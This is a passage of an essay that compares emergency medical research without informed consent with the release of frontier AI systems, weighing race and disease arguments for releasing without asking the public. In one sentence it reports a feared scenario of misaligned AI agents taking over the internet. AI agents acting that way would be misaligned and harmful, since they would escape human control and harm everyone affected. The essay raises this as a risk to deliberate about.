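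Northfield Laboratories (2007) published the results in May. Within 30 days, 47 of the 350 patients assigned to PolyHeme had died (13.4%), compared with 35 of the 364 in the control group (9.6%). If the PolyHeme patients had died at the control group's rate, about 13 fewer of them would have died. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance. But the company had set out to show that PolyHeme raised the death rate by no more than 7 percentage points, and the data could not rule out an increase as large as 7.65 points.

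Northfield preferred an analysis of the 586 patients whom staff had correctly enrolled and treated. In that analysis, 11.1% of patients died with PolyHeme and 9.1% without, which was within the margin. However, leaving out 128 patients after randomisation can make the groups less comparable. Investigators also reported 11 heart attacks with PolyHeme and three without, though Moore and colleagues say a panel of experts who did not know which treatment each patient had received later found no clear difference.

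Steven Gould, the company's chief executive, said the results should be read with remote patients in mind, because 47 million Americans lived more than an hour from a trauma centre. But the median journey in the trial took 26 minutes. Twelve hours without blood in a city hospital poorly reproduces the conditions of a long ambulance ride, because the hospital has surgeons and other treatments that an ambulance lacks. The FDA refused to license PolyHeme in 2009 and Northfield filed for bankruptcy, according to *Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers* (2023).

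The bioethicists objected to withholding an established treatment without consent. The trial did that whether or not PolyHeme worked, so the number of deaths could not show whether they were right. The results also cannot show whether the hospital phase did any harm, because the same patients had received PolyHeme in the ambulance.

Taken strictly, though, the letter's argument would also threaten RAMPART, where paramedics had an effective drug with them but gave half the patients midazolam instead. It seems fairer to ask whether the new treatment addresses a shortcoming of the existing one that matters to these patients in this setting. Midazolam did, because finding a vein for the existing drug took time and prolonged seizures. PolyHeme did in the ambulance, where there was no blood. In hospital it lost that advantage, and it had not been shown to be safer than blood, though that was the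 hope.

### The Declaration of Helsinki

The Declaration of Helsinki allows an ethics committee's approval to replace a representative's consent in emergencies, with far fewer conditions than the American rule. Whatever prevents the patients from consenting must be a necessary characteristic of the group under study, and the researchers must explain in the protocol why they need such patients. Research that is unlikely to benefit the patients must carry only minimal risk and burden.

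The Declaration's emergency provision does not mention consulting communities, and it does not ask whether existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. PolyHeme's critics would therefore have had less to work with. In one respect it is stricter, because researchers must get consent for a patient to remain in the study as soon as possible, while the American rule requires them only to inform the patient and allow her to leave. (UCSF asks its own researchers for a signed form anyway.)

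### Is it fair to the patients?

FDA describes the prospect of direct benefit as the basic rationale for the rule. The patients are in serious danger and current treatment may fail them, so a trial gives them a chance of a better one. In the PAMPer trial, for example, helicopter crews gave some injured patients plasma, the liquid part of blood, on the way to hospital. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* reports that mortality was 9.8 percentage points lower with plasma than with standard care.

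Researchers run a trial because they don't know whether the new treatment is better, and about half the patients usually get the old one. A review board can reasonably conclude that patients are not expected to do worse by taking part and may do better. That makes enrolling them defensible, but the board still doesn't know whether taking part will be good for them.

A second justification appeals to what patients would want. FDA pointed out that doctors routinely treat unconscious people who can neither accept nor refuse. Most of us would want them to, but presumably we want the doctor to choose the treatment she thinks best for us. It is less obvious that we would all agree to have it assigned at random. FDA accepted that waiving consent where people would refuse if asked "would violate ethical principles", but researchers usually can't tell who would refuse. If a fifth of the population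 would, a trial the size of PolyHeme's would enrol about 140 people who would have refused.

People can object in advance only if they have heard about the trial. Anyone who wanted to avoid PolyHeme had to wear a wristband saying so, and Grassley complained that the trial had made every American a potential "guinea pig" without a practical warning.

Another argument for emergency research without consent is fairness to future patients. If researchers could study only people who consent, patients who arrive unconscious, often the sickest, would get the least tested treatments. Requiring a relative's consent would also favour patients whose families are easy to reach. The Indian Health Service, a federal agency, gave the example of families without telephones.

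Some opponents replied that this uses people as a means to help others, and compared it to the American radiation experiments of the Cold War and to Nazi Germany. The comparison seems unfair, because the rule requires a prospect of benefit for each patient. But it shows why fairness to future patients could not justify the exception alone. Fairness to future patients would also support a trial that was bad for everyone in it, provided enough people benefited later.

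Another commenter worried about patients who survive in a vegetative state and about who would pay for their care. FDA answered that existing treatments already lead to such outcomes, and that boards and monitoring committees would watch for them. That is true, but a treatment that saves more lives can also leave more people severely disabled, and a trial that counts only deaths would record them as successes even though some might not have wanted the treatment.

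The Indian Health Service supported the rule's purpose but raised what may be the hardest objection to answer. Many minority and poor communities distrust research, often more than white middle-class communities do, so more of their members would refuse if asked. Waiving consent there would enrol more people against their will, and the communities with the most reason for distrust would bear most of that wrong. The agency wanted researchers to consider going elsewhere if a community did not agree. FDA did not give communities a veto, but said a board could decide that its community should not take part.

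## Can consulting a community replace consent?

Community consultation is the closest thing to asking permission among the protections that the FDA requires when researchers cannot ask patients for consent. An AI developer cannot get everyone's consent to a release, but it could consult a large sample of people, so the results of consultation in medicine are relevant.

### Whom to consult, and what to tell them

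Researchers usually have two communities to consult. One is the area around the hospital, which can include the paramedics and emergency staff who work there. The other is the people most likely to need the treatment. In its guidance, the FDA suggests identifying them from the records of the last 50 to 100 patients with the condition. For a trial on severe injuries, researchers might need to reach teenage boys, who have more car accidents, and their parents.

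Researchers should say plainly that they will enrol most patients without consent, and explain why. They should describe the risks and the alternative treatments, and respond to what people tell them. They can consult people through public meetings, call-in radio shows, focus groups, surveys or interactive websites, but informing elected officials is not enough on its own. A trial of a new treatment against a placebo may need more extensive consultation than a comparison of familiar drugs.

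The rule also requires public disclosure, which only has to inform people. Before the trial, researchers must publicise their plans widely enough that the community can reasonably be expected to know about them, so a legal notice alone is not enough. FDA recommends that they announce the results within a year of finishing, even if the treatment failed or the trial stopped early. They may not use these disclosures to promote an experimental drug as safe or effective.

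One commenter objected in 1996 that companies would have to reveal confidential information. FDA replied that no company has to use the exception, and that any company that does use it must accept reasonable disclosure.

### Who decides

The FDA rejects "community consent", the idea that a community's leaders can agree to a trial on behalf of its members. The Ottawa Statement likewise says that gatekeepers cannot consent for the people they represent. The community gives its opinion to the review board, and the board decides whether to approve the trial.

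The board must take objections seriously. If it approves a trial that part of the community opposes, it should record its reasons. It can exclude a group that objects, such as a religious sect, if staff can recognise its members. It can also refuse to let the trial run in that community, though no number of objections obliges it to do either.

American Indian and Alaska Native tribes can have more power than consultation gives a community. A commenter wanted FDA's rule to require a tribal government's approval for research within its jurisdiction. FDA thought this unnecessary because the rule didn't change tribes' existing authority to refuse research. Their power to veto a trial comes from self-government rather than from consultation.

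FDA has somewhat changed its view of what low attendance at a community meeting means. In 1996 it said that if few people came, the board might invite particular representatives to another meeting or might conclude that the community did not find the research objectionable. FDA warns in its later guidance that low attendance does not necessarily mean nobody objects. The later view seems right, since people miss meetings because they are at work or never heard about them.

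### How many people researchers reach

*Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes one consultation in unusual detail. The trial compared ketamine and etomidate, two sedatives doctors commonly use before putting a breathing tube into a critically ill patient. It enrolled 2,365 patients at six American hospitals.

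Before the trial, staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms. They also invited more than 200 local groups to meetings, and 156 people came to nine town halls. Another 82 attended nine smaller sessions, where people with experience of critical illness discussed the plans in detail.

Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram got about 1.2 million views. At the five hospitals that reported clicks, about 10,500 people followed the link to read more, or about 1.4% of the views there. People counted as "reached" may therefore have done anything from joining a two-hour discussion to scrolling past an advertisement.

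The work took about $18,800 and 139 hours of staff time per hospital, not counting the coordinating centre's share. Earlier trials had reported costs of $50,000 to $60,000 per hospital and timelines of up to three years. Some experts worry that such burdens slow emergency research.

Other researchers have consulted on a much smaller scale. *Community Consultation for Planned Emergent Use Research* (Smischney, Pannu and colleagues, 2018) describes a consultation at the Mayo Clinic that consisted of four focus groups.

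### How many people approve

Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019), in *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, went through nearly 16,000 pages that researchers had sent to FDA over two decades. Of 41 trials, 27 had submitted surveys, with answers from 42,448 people. One trial submitted six responses and another 7,453. Approval depended heavily on the question:

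- 86.5% would accept the trial in their community.
- 73.0% would accept being enrolled themselves.
- 68.6% would accept it for a family member.
- 58.4% approved in principle of enrolling patients without consent.

People accept a trial in their own town more readily than the principle of research without consent, perhaps because a particular treatment for a particular emergency is easier to accept than an abstract exception. Wording probably matters too, because some surveys asked whether people would "want" to be enrolled, and others asked whether they would "be okay with being included".

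The consultation method also affects how much support researchers find, though not always in the same direction. Researchers who approached people at places like community fairs found more support for running the trial locally than those who dialled random telephone numbers (89.9% against 80.6%), but less support for the general principle (53.8% against 68.2%). Fehr, Pentz and Dickert (2015), in *Learning From Experience*, reviewed nine published studies and found greater acceptance at meetings than in surveys. Discussion may reassure people, or the people who come to meetings may be more favourable to begin with.

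In those nine studies, between 45% and 93% of people would have accepted enrolment for themselves. Fehr and colleagues cautioned boards against relying too heavily on such figures, and FDA has never said how much approval is enough. Support for enrolling teenagers also varies. *A comprehensive systematic review of stakeholder attitudes* cites a telephone survey in five states in which 42.7% to 71.0% of respondents supported including 15- to 17-year-olds without written consent, only slightly below the support for including adults.

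Even when most people approve, many would still refuse. In the surveys that Feldman and colleagues collected, 15.7% of people rejected enrolment for themselves. Researchers had enrolled more than 45,000 patients under the exception by then. If the same rate held among those patients, about 7,000 of them took part in research they would have refused.

Disapproval could be higher than the surveys suggest, because researchers tended to survey different groups from the ones they later enrolled. In the United States, Black Americans made up 16.7% of the people surveyed but 29.3% of the patients enrolled. Men made up 42.9% of those surveyed and 65.6% of those enrolled. Surveys with more Black or male respondents generally found less support. For each extra ten percentage points of Black respondents, the odds of approving the principle were about 30% lower, which would take approval from 58% to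 roughly 50%. This group pattern doesn't establish what any individual thinks, but it gives boards a good reason to doubt that the average reflects the views of the patients enrolled.

*Exception from Informed Consent in Emergency Care Research* (Brown, Dickert and Silbergleit, 2025) lists unequal enrolment among the problems with the rule that remain unsolved after nearly thirty years. Severe injuries are often more common in poorer areas where more people from minorities live, so injury trials enrol more people from minorities. The Indian Health Service had a similar fear in 1996. At a session for Black participants in the sedative trial, people asked the researchers to work actively to earn trust, because of past misconduct.

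### What enrolled patients thought

People answering a community survey have to imagine an emergency. In 2019, Pittsburgh researchers telephoned patients who had been through a real one and been enrolled in the PAMPer trial of plasma for injured patients, as well as their relatives. They completed 93 interviews, covering 70 of the 169 patients enrolled in Pittsburgh, according to *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*.

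Of those interviewed, 90.3% were glad that they or their relative had been in the trial, and 88.2% agreed with the enrolment without consent. This is probably the best evidence for the emergency exception, because these people had borne the risk. But only about a quarter of the surviving patients with working contact details took part, nearly half of all respondents did not remember the enrolment, and interviews typically took place three and a half years after the injury. People who were angry with the hospital may also have been less willing to talk.

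None of the 93 had heard of PAMPer beforehand, although the researchers had publicised the trial and offered bracelets to anyone who wanted to opt out. When told about the bracelets, 8.6% said they would have used one. In a pilot trial of oestrogen for injured patients, nobody opted out, and *Feasibility and experience of using exception from informed consent* treats this as a sign of successful consultation. Given the PAMPer findings, this seems weak evidence, because people cannot opt out of a trial they don't know about.

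The interviewer then told people that plasma had saved lives, and agreement with their own enrolment rose to 94.6%. When she asked them to suppose that the plasma had made no difference or done harm, agreement fell to 79.6%. That is still high, but people who consent to a trial don't know how it will end, so approval collected after a success is a poor guide to whether people would have agreed beforehand. The problem is worse for a risk of extinction, because nobody could be surveyed after a bad result.

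### Is consultation a formality?

Critics can make a strong case that consultation is an inadequate substitute for consent. Researchers choose whom to ask and write the questions, and they don't have to show that the consultation succeeded, as *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* points out. The American College of Emergency Physicians told FDA that it was still unresolved which community should be consulted and for what purpose, according to FDAnews' *Public comments suggest changes to rule on emergency exceptions to informed consent*. In the sedative trial, 92% of those surveyed "agreed with or were indifferent to" the lack of consent, a figure that groups indifferent people with supporters.

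Nobody seems to know how often consultation has changed or stopped a trial. Lewis and colleagues used people's comments to revise documents for patients and to train staff in approaching families, but did not count the changes. Feldman and colleagues wanted the FDA to make researchers report whether they had amended their plans, which would make it possible to find out.

Community approval can also leave the disputed question unanswered. The PolyHeme researchers submitted nearly 3,000 survey responses to the FDA. These could show whether members of the public would accept the blood substitute, but not whether blood given in hospital was an "unsatisfactory" treatment.

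The best argument for consultation is that it exposes a plan to challenge. Researchers have to tell strangers, in plain language, that they intend to experiment on people without their consent, and explain what could go wrong. Doctors, journalists and politicians can read this too, and the review board can still refuse the trial. Some researchers may never propose a trial because they expect the public to strongly oppose it. FDA's files would not show this effect, since they have no record of trials that nobody proposed.

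Some commenters told FDA they thought ordinary people couldn't judge a trial, or that researchers would slant the meetings. FDA kept the consultation requirement and relied on review boards to check the information. That seems reasonable for one hospital with one board, as long as the board is willing to challenge the researchers.

All this makes consultation a useful form of scrutiny, but it does not let each patient refuse, which is the main thing consent does. A patient who would have refused is still enrolled in the trial, however many of her neighbours approved.

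### Consulting everyone

For a catastrophic AI risk, the two communities that FDA distinguishes are the same, because everyone lives in the affected area and is at risk. The number of people is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points whether the country has five million people or a billion. Surveying 1,000 people in each of 195 countries would take 195,000 interviews, less than five times as many people as the emergency researchers surveyed.

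Deciding what to tell the community would be harder. Under FDA's approach, a developer would have to explain, without advertising the product, that it did not plan to ask for consent, what could go wrong, and how likely that was. Experts disagree widely about the likelihood, so an honest account would have to include both Geoffrey Hinton's fears and Yann LeCun's dismissal of them. The developer would also have to explain the benefits, which may include new medicines.

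If a town strongly opposes a trial, a board can respond by excluding that town, but a country whose people object to frontier AI deployment would still be exposed to any resulting global catastrophe.

### What AI companies have asked the public

Some developers have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge how its models should answer difficult requests. It changed some of its rules in response and declined other suggestions.

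These exercises had more effect on a product than many emergency consultations seem to have had on a trial. Participants saw concrete rules or answers, and the companies used their views. But the participants were helping to decide how a chatbot should behave, much as patients might help write an information leaflet. The companies did not ask them whether to release the system at all, or what chance of catastrophe they would accept. A participant who would accept no chance of catastrophe had no way to stop the release, and there was no independent board to hear her objection.

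### Polls

Pollsters have asked broader questions, usually of much better samples. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15% of the AI experts it surveyed. Across 25 countries Pew polled that year, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned, while many felt both equally. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that meant slower development.

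A more relevant poll that autumn, conducted for the Future of Life Institute, found that 64% of American adults thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence, so it has an obvious interest in that answer, but the result is roughly in line with the other polls.

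These polls fall short as consultation mainly because they ask about AI in general. Respondents answered a short question without being given a description of a particular system, its tests and its known failures. Many frontier systems were already in use, and no company or government had promised to act on the answers. Majority opposition to "superhuman AI" also doesn't establish that a majority opposes next month's model. In the emergency surveys, people accepted particular trials far more readily than the general principle, which is a reason for caution here. Many people who use ChatGPT presumably also tell pollsters that they are worried about AI.

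Developers could fairly add that people answering a poll have not thought much about what they would lose by waiting. This is a reason to explain the choice properly before asking, but it does not justify going ahead without asking.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and the employees' letter

The Statement on Superintelligence, which Hinton signed in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and made "strong public buy-in" a condition of lifting it. More than 100,000 people eventually signed the statement. Requiring public buy-in is much stricter than the FDA's rule for emergency trials, which a review board may approve even if the community dislikes them.

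They did not say how to measure buy-in. In polls about the emergency trials, 73.0% accepted being enrolled themselves without consent, but only 58.4% accepted the principle, so a 60% threshold would have allowed the research under the first question and forbidden it under the second. A government that required buy-in would have to set the question, the sample and the threshold beforehand, or each side could pick whichever poll suited it.

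The Statement's organisers published a position and people who agreed with it signed, so it is not a consultation. A long list of names shows that many people object, but not what share of the public they represent. The Statement came before anyone had built the kind of system it was about, as a consultation should, but it had no legal force and developers could carry on.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories presumably needed less explanation than poll respondents, since they worked in the industry. They are a little like the paramedics and emergency staff whom FDA counts as part of the community. Researchers should listen to those staff, who know how things go wrong in practice, but the staff cannot speak for the patients. The signatories also chose to sign, so the letter does not show how many of their colleagues disagreed.

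By then the companies had released several generations of frontier systems, so the letter could affect only later ones. An employer can ignore an open letter, but less easily if the signers might leave. Pressure from them may well be more effective than a poll, but its effect depends on how much the company needs them.

A government could require more of developers than this without giving the public a veto. It could require them to publish a description of a planned release and its risks, show the same description to a random sample of people and ask for their views, and send the answers to an independent body with the power to block the release. If that body allowed the release despite widespread objections, it would have to publish its reasons, much as a review board should record its reasons in its minutes.

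## Does the AI race create an emergency of that kind?

A developer may say there is no time to ask the public about a release. The emergency exception exists because some patients will die before anyone can ask them. Some people think AI is urgent too, either because a careless rival may build a dangerous system first or because people are already dying of diseases that advanced AI might cure. They don't usually offer these arguments as grounds for skipping consent under research rules, but these arguments point to the best candidates for the emergency that the exception requires.

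### The race argument

Suppose several companies, in at least two countries, can build very capable AI, and only the careful ones wait for the public's consent. The careless ones carry on, so the public faces a dangerous system anyway, and the careful ones lose the money, staff and advanced models they need for safety research. Waiting for consent would then leave people worse off than if the careful companies had gone ahead without it.

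Anthropic made a large part of this argument in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that commitment. The company wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

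In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons besides competition: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could achieve the hardest safeguards alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a significant lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It makes no such promise when less careful rivals are close behind, which is the case the race argument is about. The company also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a responsible developer pauses and the others race past, "has not yet arisen".

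Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has since called for the industry to slow down. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) denied that his strategy meant rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He still thinks a complete stop would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. He therefore uses the race as a reason not to stop, which is a weaker claim than saying there is no time to ask people for consent.

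### Bostrom's surgery comparison

Amodei also makes the disease argument. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most detailed version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares AI development to a heart patient's choice about a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The patient may die during surgery, but without it the disease will kill her fairly soon. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

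His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

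which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If the chance of disaster is 20% today and halves every year, then under his formula, the best time to launch is in about two and a half years, when the risk has fallen to 3.4%. In his more elaborate models, the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

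The formula probably overstates the harm of waiting. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year worldwide. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is lower because most people are not yet old. With the actual death rate of about 0.8%, the same formula gives an optimal wait of more than four years and a launch risk of about 1%. That is still far more than most people would accept from a car journey (10,000 micromorts against two), but well below 3.4%.

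In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. Anyone who also cares whether later generations exist should want to wait longer. In a preface to an online version, he warned that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. A commenter on the LessWrong copy complained that readers would not realise how much the conclusion depends on such assumptions, and another replied that the title states them. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom agrees with Bostrom that one should consider an action's benefits as well as its dangers, which seems hard to dispute.

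Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, so he should not be read as saying that developers may go ahead without asking. His comparison to heart surgery suggests that they need consent, because the heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation. A surgeon who believed that bypass surgery would lengthen the average life of everyone in the waiting room could not operate on all of them without their consent, least of all on those who had come in with minor injuries.

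### Where the danger comes from

A researcher studying cardiac arrest does not cause the patient's heart to stop. AI companies do not cause cancer either, so the disease argument also rests on an independent danger. The race argument is weaker here because the danger comes from AI developers, including the one citing it. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate.

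A developer can fairly answer that no single company created the race and none can end it. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies would presumably carry on. The emergency rule also applies regardless of who caused the emergency, so a hospital could enrol a man whom its own ambulance had run over. But the hospital would have to make its drivers more careful, and it could not use the number of people being run over to justify letting them keep speeding.

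Nearly everyone in the race can cite a rival as a reason not to slow down. Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told employees that the company was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Each may be right about the others, but each is also part of what the others are reacting to, so the race is not a fixed fact in the way a stopped heart is.

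Amodei's concern about authoritarian states is partly separate from the danger of careless engineering. In January he named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and said that AI-enabled authoritarianism terrified him, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* also argues that democracies must lead in AI. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to others, and points out that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from their government's use of AI. The objection goes a bit far, since a government used to coercing its own citizens might well use the same tools abroad. But the essay is right that anyone who wants to impose a risk on the whole world because of a foreign threat must show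 that the threat exists.

### Unable to consent, or not asked

The condition that researchers want to treat leaves emergency patients unable to consent. Most people who would be exposed to a catastrophic AI risk are conscious adults who could give an opinion. Some of them would refuse, but that doesn't bring them under the emergency exception, which is for people who can't answer.

The disease argument has the same problem. If superintelligence is a treatment, most of its patients are able to give or refuse consent. People with advanced cancer are often very ill but can usually decide whether to try an experimental drug, and oncologists ask them every day. Children and people with dementia have parents or other representatives who can decide for them.

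They would also give different answers. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. Suppose again that the risk of disaster halves every year. By his formula, if an 85-year-old woman with a 10% chance of dying within the year cared only about her own survival, she would do best with a launch once the risk fell to about one in eight. A healthy 20-year-old man already has about the same yearly risk of death that a successful launch would give him. He loses almost no life expectancy by waiting another year, so he should want the launch delayed for as long as safety keeps improving and he stays young.

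The grandmother might also want to wait, for her grandson's sake. Bostrom mentions this possibility and adds that young people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. Nobody can work out from a mortality table how these wishes balance, and it would be simpler to ask people. With ordinary surgery, the disagreement wouldn't matter, because the grandmother could have the operation and the grandson could decline. But superintelligence would arrive for both of them at the same time, so they couldn't choose separately.

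Bostrom also points out that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. This matters because a slow and cautious policy may suit people in rich countries who expect to live another fifty years. It is a reason to make sure that sick and poor people are heard on an earlier launch, but it doesn't show that they would agree to one. Poor communities have often been the most suspicious of medical research done without consent.

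### Evidence of benefit

Emergency researchers need animal studies or other evidence that their treatment could help the patients who receive it. The disease argument has some evidence of this kind for its more modest claims. In the Nairobi clinics, clinicians who had an AI assistant made fewer mistakes. That is a good reason to use AI assistants in clinics, and perhaps to expect useful new drugs, but it is very weak evidence that a superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years. Bostrom assumes that figure for the sake of his model and doesn't claim to have shown it.

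Bostrom's formula also assumes that deaths fall as soon as the system launches. But he says that slightly less advanced AI probably wouldn't reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach people around the world. A superintelligence might shorten this process but presumably wouldn't eliminate it, so some of the people who die each day would die even if the launch happened tomorrow and went perfectly.

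The race argument needs evidence of a different benefit, that a careful developer's release protects people from a careless developer's. A drug acts on the patient's own disease, but releasing a carefully developed system does not by itself stop a rival from releasing a carelessly developed one a month later. The developer therefore has to explain how its release would help.

Amodei offers two explanations. The first is that Anthropic's good practices spread to other companies, because talented people choose employers partly for their safety record. The second is that well-built AI can help defend against badly built AI. Both have some support. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems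 in its own systems, and that AI is uncovering such flaws across the industry. Fixing them makes hacking harder for both people and AI systems, but nobody has tested whether it would help much against a system more intelligent than its defenders.

Haste also makes the evidence worse. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models give dangerous help with biology. The results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. An emergency researcher has data on the drug being tested, whereas a developer in a fast race may have good data only on its previous model.

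### Is there time to ask?

Emergency researchers have to spend the therapeutic window looking for someone who can consent, and for prolonged seizures that window lasts only a few minutes. The gaps between AI competitors are much longer, by Amodei's estimates. According to Mathur, Amodei said in November that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones.

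These gaps measure how long a competitor takes to catch up. They don't show that people become less safe if the leader waits three months, which a window in the medical sense would require. Even if the gaps count as a window, six months is enough time to describe a planned release, ask random samples of people in many countries about it, and publish their answers. By the logic of the emergency rule, a developer with six months should therefore ask people before the release.

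There may be less time than that if AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei believes. In September he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. But he sees this urgency as a reason for companies to slow down. He thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger and would give society time for "the necessary public deliberations".

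People dying of disease don't share a single deadline either. A month's delay may well be fatal for a man with weeks to live, even though the average person can wait. But doctors can already give some dying patients experimental drugs with their consent, without exposing everyone else. The launch date that is best for him may be wrong for most other people.

Slowing down is an alternative, at least on a small scale. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that no security or safety incident had forced the delay, and that Amodei had described the cost of his company's delays as real. Anthropic's shares rose, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, although the company had gone public less than two weeks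 earlier and its investors might have been expected to object. One day's trading is weak evidence against the idea that no company can wait a few weeks.

A long slowdown is harder. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would not accept one that let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he wants to keep advanced chips from China in the meantime. China may see little reason to cooperate on those terms. Bostrom lists many ways a badly designed pause could go wrong. Development might move to secret or military programmes, or to countries that care less about safety, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He thinks a leading developer that uses up its lead to take extra precautions would run fewer of these risks, although that lead may be only a few months.

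FDA's emergency exception applies when existing treatments are "unproven or unsatisfactory", and a developer could try to invoke it because a coordinated slowdown is unproven. That would be an odd reason to try release first, since governments can usually end a failed slowdown and try something else, but nobody can undo a catastrophic release.

Neither argument seems to describe the kind of emergency the 1996 rule was written for. The disease argument begins with a real and independent danger, but the people it concerns can be asked for consent. The race argument at least explains why a developer might be afraid to wait for their answer.

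### The Gulf War waiver

The US government once waived consent for people who were awake and able to answer. In late 1990, American troops were gathering in Saudi Arabia for a war with Iraq, which had used chemical weapons against Iran and against its own Kurdish citizens. The Defense Department wanted to give the troops two products that the FDA had not approved for the purpose. One was pyridostigmine bromide, a pill meant to make the standard antidotes work better if a soldier was later exposed to the nerve agent soman. The other was a vaccine against botulinum toxin. Researchers could not get the ordinary proof that the pill worked in people, because they would have had to give volunteers a lethal dose of nerve agent.

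On 21 December 1990 the FDA issued an interim rule that let its commissioner waive consent, at the Defense Department's request, for a particular military operation involving combat or the threat of it. A review board had to approve the waiver, which was allowed only if no satisfactory alternative existed and expired after a year at most. The rule's legal basis was that consent was "not feasible". The department reasoned that it could not accept a refusal, even from a soldier able to read a form and make up his mind, because an unprotected soldier might die and would also endanger his comrades and the mission.

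An unnamed serviceman sued, and the trial judge in *Doe v. Sullivan* (1991) dismissed the case because he considered the use of the drugs a military decision that courts should not second-guess. He also thought that giving drugs to protect troops was not the sort of scientific investigation that "research" suggests. The appeals court was willing to review the rule but upheld it in July, after the war had ended. Writing for the court, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, accepted that FDA could reasonably read the law's exception for cases where consent is "not feasible" to cover combat conditions.

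About 250,000 troops are thought to have taken the pills, and about 8,000 received the vaccine, which commanders in the Gulf had decided to make voluntary. Later reviews found that the military had not done what it had agreed to do. In 1996, a presidential advisory committee on Gulf War veterans' illnesses criticised the Department of Defense for keeping poor records and not giving troops adequate information. The FDA reached similar conclusions in 1997. Many soldiers never received the information sheet on the pills, which was meant to make up, in a small way, for not asking for their consent. The poor records also made it hard to find out afterwards whether the pills had harmed anyone. Expert panels have disagreed about whether the pills contributed to veterans' chronic illnesses.

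Congress took the decision away from FDA in 1998, and in 1999 FDA replaced its interim rule. Under the new rule, only the President could waive consent for troops, after finding in writing that getting it was not feasible, was contrary to their best interests, or was not in the interests of national security. The rule also set stricter requirements for review, information and record-keeping. The need for a presidential waiver had a practical effect in 2003 and 2004, when a federal judge stopped the military's compulsory anthrax vaccinations because he found that the vaccine was not properly licensed for inhaled anthrax, and no President had waived consent.

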